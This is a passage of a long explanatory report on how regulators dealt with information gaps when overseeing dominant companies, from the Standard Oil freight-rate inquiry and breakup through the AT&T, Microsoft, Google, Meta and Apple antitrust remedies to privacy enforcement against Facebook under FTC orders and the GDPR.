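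Some of Standard's advantages were public. In New England, certain railways refused to prorate, meaning they would not share a single through rate with the lines bringing oil from the west. Standard avoided the problem by sending its oil by pipeline to the coast and then by water. On the Pacific coast, two railways paid most independent refiners for the use of the refiners' own tank cars only when the cars were full, but paid Standard's companies for the empty return trips too.

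On 4 May Roosevelt sent the report to Congress with his own *Special Message* (1906), in which he estimated that the secret rates were worth at least $750,000 a year to Standard. He wrote that the company had benefited from them "almost up to the present moment", in effect until Garfield's inquiry. The railways had corrected most of the rates soon after Garfield discovered them, which Roosevelt took both as an admission that the rates were wrong and as proof that the Bureau worked.

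Standard denied receiving any secret rates or unlawful favours, and pointed out that Garfield himself had found almost no rebates "in the technical sense" on interstate business. It said that the few in California were refunds of overcharges. It also said that the rates from its refinery at Whiting, near Chicago, had been open to every kind of shipper for 20 years, and that no competitor had a refinery within 100 miles. The company complained that it had supplied the facts itself and "a man with a muckrake" had picked out the damaging ones. It said that the railways had made their corrections without any suggestion from Standard.

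Parts of Standard's reply were reasonable. Standard had paid for its pipelines and was entitled to some benefit from them, and it was the New England railways that had decided not to prorate. The point about Whiting was weaker, because a low rate from Whiting could hurt an Ohio refiner trying to sell in the same Illinois town. The argument about rebates was mostly about words. A railway could charge the full rate and return part of it, or simply charge a lower rate, and Garfield considered the difference "merely one of accounting".

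Publicity led the railways to drop most of the secret rates within about fifteen months of the House's request, with no new law and no verdict. But Garfield thought that many more discounts might exist on small local shipments he had barely examined, and exposure did little to change the open rates, which had never been hidden. He also told the president that railway representatives, like Standard's, denied wrongdoing (*Letter from James Rudolph Garfield to Theodore Roosevelt*, 1906). Nothing prevented the railways from offering new discounts once the Bureau moved on to another industry.

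### Evidence the government could not use in court

The Bureau's earlier investigation of the meat-packing companies had shown the danger of compelling evidence and then trying to prosecute with it. The Bureau's witnesses had the same legal protection as those before the ICC, so a person forced to give evidence could gain immunity from prosecution over it. The Bureau accepted in its 1904 report that the Commissioner could not use his compulsory powers to enforce other agencies' criminal laws. Roosevelt nevertheless had the Bureau share the meat packers' files with the Justice Department, which was prosecuting them. In 1906 a federal judge, J. Otis Humphrey, ruled that the individual defendants, who ran the companies, were immune because they had given the Bureau information under what amounted to compulsion, though the case against the companies themselves could continue.

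Roosevelt asked Congress to correct this interpretation, and in June 1906 Congress limited immunity to individuals who gave evidence under oath in response to a subpoena. The Supreme Court had meanwhile ruled, in a case involving the tobacco trust, that the government could examine the books of any corporation in interstate trade. The government could now use a company's records against it more safely, although it still had to choose between compelling a manager to testify and convicting him.

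Publishing the Bureau's findings could also interfere with prosecution. When the Bureau finished its next oil report in May 1907, Roosevelt held back some findings in case they harmed the government's lawsuit against Standard, according to the Richmond Planet's *The Oil Trust Violates Law* (1907).

### Setting rates and opening the books

In his message of May 1906, Roosevelt called lawsuits over freight rates "often a necessary method" but utterly inadequate by themselves. He wanted the ICC to be able to replace an unfair rate with a fair one at once, subject only to limited review by the courts. He also wanted its examiners to go through a railway's affairs as thoroughly as bank examiners went through a bank's. He argued that railways needed this regulation for their own protection, because a shipper as large as Standard could force concessions from them that they were "powerless to refuse"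 alone.

Congress granted much of this in the Hepburn Act of June 1906. The ICC could now set a reasonable maximum rate when a shipper complained. It could prescribe the form of a railway's accounts, forbid the railway to keep any others, and send examiners to inspect the books. The Act also made interstate oil pipelines common carriers, which had to accept other companies' oil.

Uniform accounts were a direct response to blind billing. Suppose a railway publishes a rate of 20 cents a barrel and carries 100,000 barrels at that rate. Its books should show $20,000 in revenue. If they show $13,000, an examiner knows to look for a discount, even if every waybill is blank. The railway can still cheat by recording a false quantity or putting the refund under another heading, but then it has to falsify several records instead of leaving one box empty. Because all railways keep their books in the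 same form, the examiner can also compare them without learning each company's own system.

Lamoreaux credits Garfield's report with spurring Congress to pass the Act. The FTC, the federal competition agency that replaced the Bureau in 1915, likewise traces parts of the Act to the Bureau's recommendations. But Congress was already considering the bill when the report appeared, so Garfield gave its supporters new evidence rather than starting the campaign. The accounting rules' effect on Standard is also hard to measure, because the railways had withdrawn most of the known secret rates before the Act passed. The rules mainly made such rates harder to bring back. They did not open the accounts of Standard's refineries, and the pipeline rule took longer to have any effect. In May 1907, the Bureau found that Standard still largely refused to carry other companies' oil in its pipelines.

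### The lawsuit and the 34 companies

By the end of May 1906, Roosevelt expected the next steps to go beyond railway rates and use antitrust law. In the *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to James Rudolph Garfield* (1906), he asked which secret rates the railways had kept until publication and which cases should go to the Justice Department. He also wondered whether there was "any radical remedy" for a corporation that behaved as Standard had.

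The government sued Standard under the Sherman Act that November. According to the economist George Bittlingmayer, it also considered criminal charges, and in 1907 it rejected the company's offer to settle. The Justice Department's new antitrust unit averaged only five lawyers during Roosevelt's presidency, though it hired others for particular cases. The government's brief to the Supreme Court ran to 1,071 pages.

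The Bureau's 1907 report supported the government's case. In 1904 Standard and its affiliates refined more than 84 percent of the crude oil processed in American refineries and produced more than 86 percent of the country's lamp oil, but they owned only about a sixth of the crude supply. Herbert Knox Smith, who had succeeded Garfield, concluded that Standard's power rested mainly on its control of transport. This mattered legally because it suggested that the company had not won its position simply by refining oil better.

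The Supreme Court ruled against Standard on 15 May 1911. Chief Justice Edward White announced what became known as the rule of reason, under which the Sherman Act banned only unreasonable restraints of trade. A company's size alone was not an offence. But Standard had acquired 90 percent of the market through four decades of takeovers and unfair practices, and White thought this justified a presumption of illegality, which the company's history then confirmed. The Court ordered the holding company to give up its subsidiaries, which left 34 separate companies.

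White's opinion also described Standard as having cut prices locally to suppress competition. The case became the textbook example of predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to ruin a rival and then raises its prices. In 1958 the economist John McGee reexamined the trial record and argued that Standard had not done this systematically. He thought the tactic would have been foolish. If Standard sold 80 barrels for every 20 a rival sold, and both priced a dollar a barrel below cost, Standard would lose $80 while the rival lost $20. The rival could also close its refinery and reopen when prices recovered. Buying the rival would usually be cheaper. According to *Antitrust and Business History*, the debate continues a century after the case, partly because it bears on whether companies ever use predatory pricing.

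McGee's argument does not refute the freight evidence. A refiner who expects to pay more than Standard for every shipment has reason to sell his business, even if Standard never cuts its prices. Lamoreaux, drawing on research by Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein, attributes the company's rise more to rebates than to efficiency, because a refinery could reach the most efficient size with far less capacity than Standard had. Some historians reply that the rebates were fair payment for large shipments that saved the railways money. That could explain a discount on Standard's own oil, but it is a poor explanation for a drawback on a competitor's oil, because Standard did not save the railways any money on those shipments.

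Critics also object that the complaints came from Standard Oil's rivals. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* argues that antitrust cases often begin with a company's rivals and ignore its customers. The rivals did have an interest in the case, but they were also the people best placed to notice that freight rates were unfair, and the Bureau could check their complaints against the railways' records.

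### What the breakup changed

The Court's order separated the companies, but each Standard shareholder received shares in all the successors, so the same people still owned them all. An investor who owns a tenth of each of two companies gains nothing when one takes $1 million of profit from the other, and loses if competition lowers both companies' profits. Winerman notes that this common ownership at least delayed effective competition. The combined value of the shares rose 47 percent within a year and nearly quadrupled within six years. During the 1912 presidential campaign, Roosevelt called the remedy a farce and said that prices had risen and independent companies were in more danger than before. He was running against William Howard Taft, whose government had won the case, and arguing for federal supervision of large companies instead of breakups.

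The rise in the shares does not prove that the breakup failed, because demand for petrol was growing and would have made oil companies more valuable anyway. Economists try to remove such influences by calculating an abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the wider market

*The Competitive Effects of Trust-Busting* (Burns, 1977) used portfolio analysis to study whether breaking up trusts increased competition. If investors expected the breakup to end Standard's monopoly profits, its shares should have done worse than predicted on bad news from the courts. *Titan Agonistes* (2004) examined the main events in Rockefeller's antitrust case and found no statistically significant abnormal returns for shareholders. Rockefeller's fortune tripled after the ruling. This is evidence against a sudden loss of monopoly profits, but weaker evidence about the long run. The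 case had lasted more than four years, so investors may have adjusted gradually, and they may also have misjudged how the industry would develop.

Standard's dominance of the industry was probably weakening before the Court acted. New oil fields in Texas and California had brought in competitors, and the Bureau found that these were the fields where Standard had not taken most of the crude oil traffic from the railways. Standard itself counted at least 125 competing refineries in 1906. Taylor's *Do court-ordered breakups spur innovation?* puts Standard's share of refining before the breakup at about three quarters, below the Bureau's 84 percent for 1904, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Critics of the breakup argue that it had no discernible effect on output or prices because the company was already losing ground in a fast-growing industry.

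By 1919 the successors together refined 44 percent of American crude oil, a steeper fall than the earlier figures suggest. Taylor points out that each successor was confined to its own district, where local competitors could challenge it more easily. This division also meant that the successors at first overlapped little with each other. The figures don't separate the effect of the breakup from the effects of new oil fields and the growth of motoring.

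Taylor also counted oil-refining patents from 1876 to 1922 to test whether the breakup led to more inventions. After allowing for oil prices, oil output and the passage of time, refiners applied for about 2.6 fewer patents a year after the ruling, but the standard error was 15, so the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. Growth in oil output explained much more than the breakup did. A longer comparison found about 72 more patents a year after the breakup, with a standard error of 36. But it used only 26 observations, and Taylor warns that it cannot cleanly separate the breakup's effect from the general rise in patents over time. Americans were also buying far more cars in those decades, which gave refiners a strong reason to get more petrol from each barrel of crude.

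## Do antitrust remedies work against dominant technology companies?

A structural remedy splits a company or makes it sell a business. The usual argument for it is that the government doesn't have to monitor how the separated companies behave in order to enforce it. The court needs to know a great deal when it decides how to divide the company, but afterwards the new companies should have their own reasons to compete. For example, once Standard Oil had distributed the shares of its subsidiaries in 1911, the government could enforce the Supreme Court's order without monitoring how the new companies priced kerosene. A conduct remedy leaves the company whole and dictates how it must behave, so someone has to keep checking whether it complies.

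Software makes that checking harder. Suppose a court orders a company that runs an auction to treat rivals' bids like its own. If engineers change the auction software once a week, a six-year order covers about 312 versions, and any of them could favour the company through a small delay or a slightly different fee. An inspector's understanding of the first version would soon be out of date.

### AT&T's patents and its break-up

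AT&T and its subsidiaries ran most of the American telephone network and bought their equipment from one of those subsidiaries, Western Electric. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. Seven years later it settled for a conduct remedy under a consent decree (a settlement that a court can enforce). AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of most businesses other than regulated telephone service.

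The patent rule needed unusually little supervision. The list of existing patents was fixed, and each patent publicly described an invention, so companies needed little further help from Bell to use it.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured what other inventors did with the patents. They matched Bell's patents with similar ones from other companies and compared how many later inventions built on each group:

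effect = change in follow-on inventions for Bell patents − change for matched patents

An earlier version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), estimated that follow-on inventions rose 17 percent for Bell's patents relative to the comparison group, and credited most of the increase to young and small companies. The increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. In telephone equipment, Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric, so a rival with free patents had few customers. The decree kept Bell itself out of most other industries. Matching cannot fully rule out that Bell's inventions, which included the transistor, would have become more useful in those years anyway.

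The government sued again in November 1974, this time over AT&T's treatment of companies that wanted to sell long-distance calls or connect their own equipment to the network. The two sides agreed on a break-up in January 1982, and it took effect two years later. AT&T kept its long-distance service, its research arm, Bell Labs, and Western Electric. It gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms.

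Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that American inventors' patenting in telecommunications rose by 19 percent after the break-up. Companies unrelated to Bell produced the increase. Bell's successors patented less, but their number of top inventions did not fall, which partly answers the fear that a break-up would ruin Bell Labs. American patenting grew in many fields in the 1980s, so the estimate depends on how well it accounts for that general rise. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), which presents the same research, acknowledges that economists have little evidence on the effects of break-ups, and recommends them only where the benefits are large and no cheaper remedy would achieve them.

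The court still had to supervise the industry after the break-up. Each regional company kept a local monopoly and would have had AT&T's old reasons to favour its own services, so the decree barred these companies from long-distance calls, equipment manufacturing and, at first, information services. Judge Harold Greene spent the next twelve years ruling on requests for exceptions, until Congress replaced the decree in 1996. He could rely on the Federal Communications Commission, which had regulated telephones since 1934. The break-up saved the court work where it left no monopoly, but elsewhere it came with conduct rules that needed as much attention as any others.

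### Who could read Microsoft's documentation?

American and European authorities tried two ways of getting expert help in their cases against Microsoft. Both cases came to depend on the documentation of Microsoft's protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange files, passwords and other data with servers. Companies selling rival server software needed these rules to make their products work with Windows. Unlike Bell's patents, the rules were secret, and Microsoft had never written many of them down in a form outsiders could use.

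The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998, mainly over its efforts to suppress competition from Netscape's web browser. A judge ordered the company split in two in June 2000. An appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly but threw out the break-up, and in November 2002 a different judge approved a remedy that restricted Microsoft's conduct instead. Among other things, Microsoft had to license some of its communications protocols and pay for a Technical Committee of three software experts to monitor its compliance. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee had an office on Microsoft's campus and could interview employees and read source code. However, it could not fine Microsoft, its members could not testify in court, and the government could not use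 its findings as evidence.

The committee's engineers were good at finding errors and gaps in the documentation because they tried to build working software from it alone. They were less able to make Microsoft fix the problems quickly. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documentation and accept an extension of part of the judgment. In January 2008, more than five years after the judgment, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that licensees still lacked a complete and accurate version, and she extended most of the rest of the judgment. It expired in May 2011, three and a half years later than planned.

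The server maker Sun Microsystems complained about Microsoft to the European Commission in December 1998. In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and gave it 120 days to supply the protocol information. It also ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player. Microsoft charged the same price for that version as for the full one, and almost nobody bought it.

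In October 2005 the Commission appointed the computer scientist Neil Barrett, from a list Microsoft had proposed, as a monitoring trustee to judge the documentation. Barrett reported that programmers could not use it and called it "totally unfit at this stage for its intended purpose". Microsoft disputed this and offered access to source code instead, but source code shows what a program does without identifying which parts a rival must reproduce. In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft €280.5 million, or €1.5 million for each of 187 days of delay, and threatened to double the daily rate. Microsoft delivered revised documentation later that year.

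Ordinary fines are so large because violations are hard to detect, a problem that a daily penalty partly avoids. Barrett could tell that the documentation was inadequate by reading it, so the Commission did not have to uncover a hidden act. Even so, the daily penalty of €1.5 million was less than 2 percent of Microsoft's daily revenue at the time, and the company had held out for six months. The European fines may also have sped up the American rewrite, because the American and European documentation covered overlapping protocols.

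Microsoft and the Commission then argued about the price. Microsoft had first asked licensees for 2.98 percent of their product revenue for the secret information, and more for its patents. A rival with €10 million in sales would have paid €298,000 a year for the information alone. In October 2007 Microsoft reduced the charge for the information to a single payment of €10,000. The Commission fined it €899 million for the earlier prices, and a court later cut the fine to €860 million. Developers of Samba, a free program that lets other systems work with Windows networks, obtained the documentation in December 2007, nine years after Sun's complaint.

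On 17 September 2007 the EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld most of the 2004 decision but struck out the trustee's powers. It ruled that the Commission could hire experts to advise it, but could not empower an independent trustee to demand documents, source code and access to employees on the trustee's own initiative, or make Microsoft pay for the trustee. In 2009 the Commission replaced the trustee with technical consultants it called on when needed.

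Later events showed the risk of relying on Microsoft's own reports. In 2009 the company promised to show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers, and the European Commission let it report on its own compliance. From May 2011 to July 2012 the screen was missing from about 15 million computers, which Microsoft blamed on a technical error. The Commission did not notice for over a year, though it could have checked for the screen on a new computer without any knowledge of source code. It fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013.

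### Google keeps Chrome

American authorities used the committee model again with Google. In October 2020 the Justice Department and a group of states sued the company over contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. By 2021 Google was paying $26.3 billion a year for these placements, almost four times its other search costs combined, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). About half of American searches went through these placements.

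Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that the contracts had illegally protected Google's monopoly. The contracts deprived rivals of users, and therefore of the data on searches and clicks that a search engine needs to improve. Google had also deliberately widened the information gap between itself and regulators. It systematically destroyed employees' internal messages, even after it had notice to preserve evidence, and trained staff not to create "bad" evidence.

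In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta rejected a forced sale of Google's Chrome browser. Under a standard from the Microsoft litigation, American courts require stronger proof that illegal conduct caused a company's dominance before they impose a more drastic remedy. Mehta found that the causal link was stronger in Google's case than in Microsoft's, but not strong enough to justify a sale. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to give qualified competitors a one-time copy of part of its search index, the catalogue of web pages behind its results, and some user data. Google must also supply these competitors with search results and text advertisements for five years. A competitor can use Google's results for up to 40 percent of its searches in the first year, and the limit then falls so that competitors have to build their own indexes.

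Google can still pay to be the default search engine as long as distributors can change the default every year. The government wanted to ban the payments. Judge Mehta agreed that a ban might increase competition, and that distributors would otherwise tend to stay with Google because it could pay more. But he feared that losing the money would hurt companies such as Apple and Mozilla and, through them, other markets. The states have since told the appeals court that Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

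A Technical Committee advises on which companies qualify for the data and on how to protect users' privacy. It can also help standardise licences and recommend ways to gradually reduce competitors' reliance on Google's results, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. Google (2025) argued in its brief on the final judgment that the government's version "impermissibly delegates substantive powers" to the committee. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Google's appeal, called the arrangement improper continuing oversight by a court. Microsoft's committee had caused fewer disputes of this kind because it mostly checked documents, whereas Google's committee will influence which rivals receive the company's data.

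The committee also needs expertise. *Designing the Technical Committee* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a blueprint for its work. Several contributors come from university research centres, and others work for DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, and adMarketplace, an advertising company. Like Standard Oil's rivals, Google's competitors are well placed to spot evasion but stand to gain from terms that are generous to them.

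Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to pause some of the remedies. The government appealed in February, but only over the payments, not Chrome. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so no appeals court had ruled by early December. Meanwhile, the two sides were still arguing about what the order required. Google complained that the enforcers were demanding more than Mehta had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

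### Google keeps its ad exchange

Google's advertising-technology case shows how the capability gap between a company and its regulators can prevent a structural remedy from ever starting. When a person opens a news site, software auctions the advertising space in a fraction of a second. Google runs the main tool that publishers use to offer the space (DFP), an exchange that holds auctions (AdX) and a popular tool that advertisers use to bid (AdWords). The government sued in January 2023, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied its publisher tool to its exchange.

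The government wanted Google to sell the exchange. The Department of Justice (2025) argued in its post-trial brief that only structural relief would keep the court from becoming a "central planner" of the industry. Google replied that outsiders did not understand its systems well enough to redesign them. In its post-trial brief, Google cited the government's lead technical expert, who had testified that Google's engineers knew the products better than he did. Google also said its system handled 55 million requests a second, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules*.

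Both arguments rest on the court's limited technical knowledge. If the court cannot tell whether engineers can separate Google's ad exchange safely, it will hesitate to order a sale, but it will also struggle for years to tell whether Google is running a combined system fairly.

On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected a sale as "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*). She thought a break-up too complex and criticised the government for not securing a buyer, although potential buyers had testified that they first needed to examine the business (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*). She also gave little weight to evidence that Google had invented new tactics whenever it abandoned old ones. In her view, the law did not require certainty that a monopolist would have no incentive to reoffend.

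Google must instead connect its exchange and its publisher tool to rival products, share auction data and stop AdWords from favouring its own exchange. A monitor and a technical committee will supervise Google for six years; the government had asked for fifteen. The Department of Justice (2026) called this substantial relief. It also said that Google's executives repeatedly offered new concessions while testifying, including a promise to disclose how its auctions work. The threat of a break-up may therefore have improved the conduct remedy. Montoya, who wanted a sale, considers the new rules a good first step but regrets that Brinkema rejected most of the provisions against retaliation.

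Google has appealed, and publishers suing it separately in New York have asked a judge not to delay their trial for the appeal, as Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* (2025) estimated that appeals could take 18 to 30 months, which would put the result between early 2028 and early 2029.

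The European Commission took a different view of the same conduct. It said that only a sale of part of Google's business would end the company's conflicts of interest, then fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. A year after the fine, it had not forced a sale (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

### Meta wins and Apple disobeys

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, then called Facebook, in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC said the purchases had removed competitors from the market for keeping up with friends and family. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not proved that the company had a current monopoly, which was required regardless of Meta's position when it made the purchases.

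By then people used the apps differently. Posts from friends took up only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram. Most of the rest went to videos and other material from strangers, and Boasberg found that TikTok and YouTube were close substitutes for that. He noted that his early opinions in the case had not mentioned TikTok. The FTC appealed in January 2026. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the government has now failed in all three of its attempts to break up a large technology company, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

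A private company got a remedy against Apple more quickly, but Apple then undermined it. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued in August 2020 over Apple's control of iPhone apps and its commission of up to 30 percent on purchases inside them. Epic lost most of its claims in September 2021, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple under California law to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. Appeals delayed the order until January 2024.

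Apple then let developers link to their own websites but charged them 27 percent on the resulting purchases. A developer would save 30 cents in commission on a $10 purchase but would then have to pay a card processor, which could easily cost as much. By May 2024 only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt, banned the commission on linked purchases and referred the matter to prosecutors. She had found from internal documents that Apple knew its terms would make the links unattractive, and that a finance executive had lied about those terms under oath.

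Epic made this discovery possible because it had the money and motive to keep returning to court, and the court could compel Apple to hand over its documents. No technical committee was involved, and the judge did not need to understand Apple's software to see the effect of a 27 percent commission. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but said that Apple could seek some commission. The Supreme Court will hear the dispute in January 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Supreme Court won't hear Apple & Epic's case until January 2027* (2026).

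### Rules written in advance

The EU designed its Digital Markets Act to avoid years of argument over whether a company has a monopoly and has abused it. The Commission designates platforms as "gatekeepers", mainly based on their size, and they must then follow a list of rules, such as letting app developers direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. Gatekeepers have to demonstrate that they comply. If they don't comply, the Commission can fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated offences, and can order a structural remedy for systematic violations.

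The European Commission has fined Apple over its rules on outside payments under both ordinary antitrust law and the new Digital Markets Act, and the case under the Act was faster. Spotify complained about the rules in March 2019, and the Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion under antitrust law five years later. The Commission opened a case about similar restrictions under the Act in March 2024 and fined Apple €500 million thirteen months later. It had already studied Apple for years by then, so the Act alone does not explain the speed. Apple changed its terms in June 2025 and challenged the €500 million fine in court. On the day of that fine, the Commission also fined Meta €200 million in a case about users' choice over their personal data.

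The Digital Markets Act spares regulators much of the argument about markets, but they still have to do most of the technical work. In March 2025 the European Commission specified how Apple must open nine iPhone features to watches, headphones and other devices from rival makers. Apple challenged the decision and has delayed some new features in Europe, which it blames on the Act. Apple has also raised security objections, and its engineers know better than the Commission which of them are real.

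### Did new technology do more than enforcement?

The table gives the time from the first complaint to the remedy in each case, and how the market had changed by then.

| Case | Complaint | Remedy | Time | The market by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T patents | January 1949 | January 1956 | 7 years | The transistor was creating new industries, but Bell still dominated telephones |
| AT&T break-up | November 1974 | January 1984 | 9 years 1 month | Rivals had begun selling long-distance calls |
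| Microsoft, US | May 1998 | November 2002 | 4 years 6 months | Netscape had lost the browser market |
| Microsoft, EU | December 1998 | March 2004; cheap licence October 2007 | 5 years 3 months; 8 years 10 months | Microsoft led in the server software at issue |
| Google search | October 2020 | December 2025 | 5 years 1 month | AI chatbots had begun to answer some searches |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | September 2026 | 3 years 7 months | Google still dominated, though AI threatened the open web |
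| Meta | December 2020 | None; Meta won in November 2025 | 4 years 11 months | TikTok had become a major rival |
| Epic against Apple | August 2020 | September 2021; in force January 2024 | 1 year 1 month; 3 years 5 months | Apple still controlled iPhone apps |
| Apple under the Digital Markets Act | March 2024 (case opened) | April 2025 | 1 year 1 month | Little change |

Critics of antitrust enforcement argue that new technology usually removes a dominant company before the courts do. Microsoft is their best example. Its Internet Explorer had over 90 percent of the browser market when the American judgment took effect, and it lost most of that to Firefox and then to Google's Chrome. Smartphones also made Windows less important, and neither the protocol licences nor the browser choice screen contributed much to that. Google makes a similar argument about its own market. In *Why we're appealing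 the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) says the court failed to account for the rapid pace of innovation and competition from well-funded start-ups.

Supporters of enforcement reply that the new companies needed room to grow. Microsoft could have made Windows steer users away from Google's young search engine, but it was under a court order and several governments were watching it. In 2019 Bill Gates said that, without the distraction of the antitrust case, Microsoft would have won the phone market that went to Android. His account is useful evidence but also a flattering explanation for a business failure, and nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done without the case.

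Search is a harder example for the critics. Google's share of American searches rose from 80 percent in 2009 to nearly 90 percent in 2020, and was nearly 95 percent on phones, so the arrival of the smartphone strengthened it. Chatbots may be more dangerous to Google, but Judge Mehta and the government drew opposite conclusions from them. Mehta thought it more acceptable to let Google keep paying for default placements because AI companies had the money to compete for them. The government warns in its appeal brief that the opportunity for competition may disappear if Google can use its monopoly profits against the newcomers.

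AT&T provides better evidence that enforcement can help competitors grow, because the patent study has a comparison group. Free patents helped small companies in industries that Bell could not enter, but had no measurable effect in telephone equipment, where Bell still controlled the customers. Microwave radio let rivals carry long-distance calls cheaply, but this alone did not open the market because they still needed AT&T's local lines to reach most households. After the break-up, the local companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms, and AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 percent to roughly half by the mid-1990s.

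## Has data-protection law changed what the largest platforms do?

Data-protection law governs what a company may do with information about people. Its enforcers depend on what the company tells them even more than antitrust courts do, because most of the evidence is in databases that only the company's engineers can search. Facebook users have no way of noticing that someone has copied their profiles, whereas Standard Oil's rivals could at least suspect that it paid less for freight.

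### Facebook's first privacy order

In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook had told people they could keep their information private and then repeatedly made it public. Facebook had to get users' express consent before sharing their information beyond what their privacy settings allowed, run a "comprehensive privacy program" and hire an outside professional to assess it every two years for twenty years. Facebook paid no fine. The FTC (2012) told a member of the public who had asked for one that the law it had used allowed penalties only for later breaches of the order, not for the original deception.

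The order, printed in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, required each assessor to certify that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protection. Facebook chose and paid the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments, with the FTC's approval. PwC started from a list of controls written by Facebook's managers and tested whether Facebook operated them. This method can catch a skipped review or a missing signature, but it is much worse at showing that the company chose the wrong controls, or what an outside developer did with data after downloading it.

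That second weakness mattered in the Cambridge Analytica case. From late 2013, Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, ran a personality quiz through a Facebook app that about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends too. By Facebook's estimate, information on up to 87 million people may have reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The Guardian reported on the transfer in December 2015. Facebook demanded that Kogan and the consultancy delete the data, accepted their assurances that they had, and did not tell the affected users until after the press reported the story again in March 2018. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 covered the month when Facebook learned of the transfer, but still found the controls effective.

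The 2012 order did allow the FTC to penalize Facebook for later violations. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order, a penalty the FTC called one of the largest the US government had ever assessed for any violation. It was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, yet the company's share price rose when newspapers reported the figure. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement because they thought it left Facebook's incentives to collect data unchanged.

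The new order was meant to fix the assessments by requiring assessors to gather and sample evidence themselves instead of relying mainly on managers' assertions. According to the FTC (2019), Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers also had to certify its compliance separately every quarter, and they could personally face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. Only a new privacy committee of the board could remove the compliance officers.

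The assessments did become more critical. In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program, and it proposed to ban Meta (formerly Facebook) from profiting from minors' data. Meta challenged the FTC in court. The company says it has spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019, a figure that reflects the cost of the order but doesn't measure how much safer users' data is.

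### One authority for a continent

Meanwhile, the European Union had introduced larger penalties through its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for everything it does with personal data, and it must be able to show that it complies. For the most serious breaches, an authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Meta's maximum fine is now €6.84 billion, according to *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows* (Rijo, 2026).

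Every member state has its own data-protection authority. When a case crosses borders, the authority in the country where the company has its main European base takes the lead. It investigates, then sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If they raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", the lead authority must amend the draft or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the authorities sit. Having a lead authority spares companies from answering to two dozen regulators at once, but it also lets them influence which regulator they get. Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X have their European bases in Ireland, and Amazon's is in Luxembourg.

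Ireland's Data Protection Commission, a small agency, oversees much of the world's personal data. Its budget in 2025 was €29.12 million, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The ceiling on Meta's fines implies an annual turnover of €171 billion, so Meta takes in the equivalent of the agency's budget in about an hour and a half. The agency employed 295 people at the end of the year, up from 196 three years earlier, and their work also covered school cameras and sports clubs' membership lists. It was still recruiting "regulatory technologists" and had only begun fitting out a technology lab for investigations. When the agency asked the Irish government for more money, it pointed out that the European Commission had 270 staff and €55 million for the Digital Services Act alone, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers*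 (2025).

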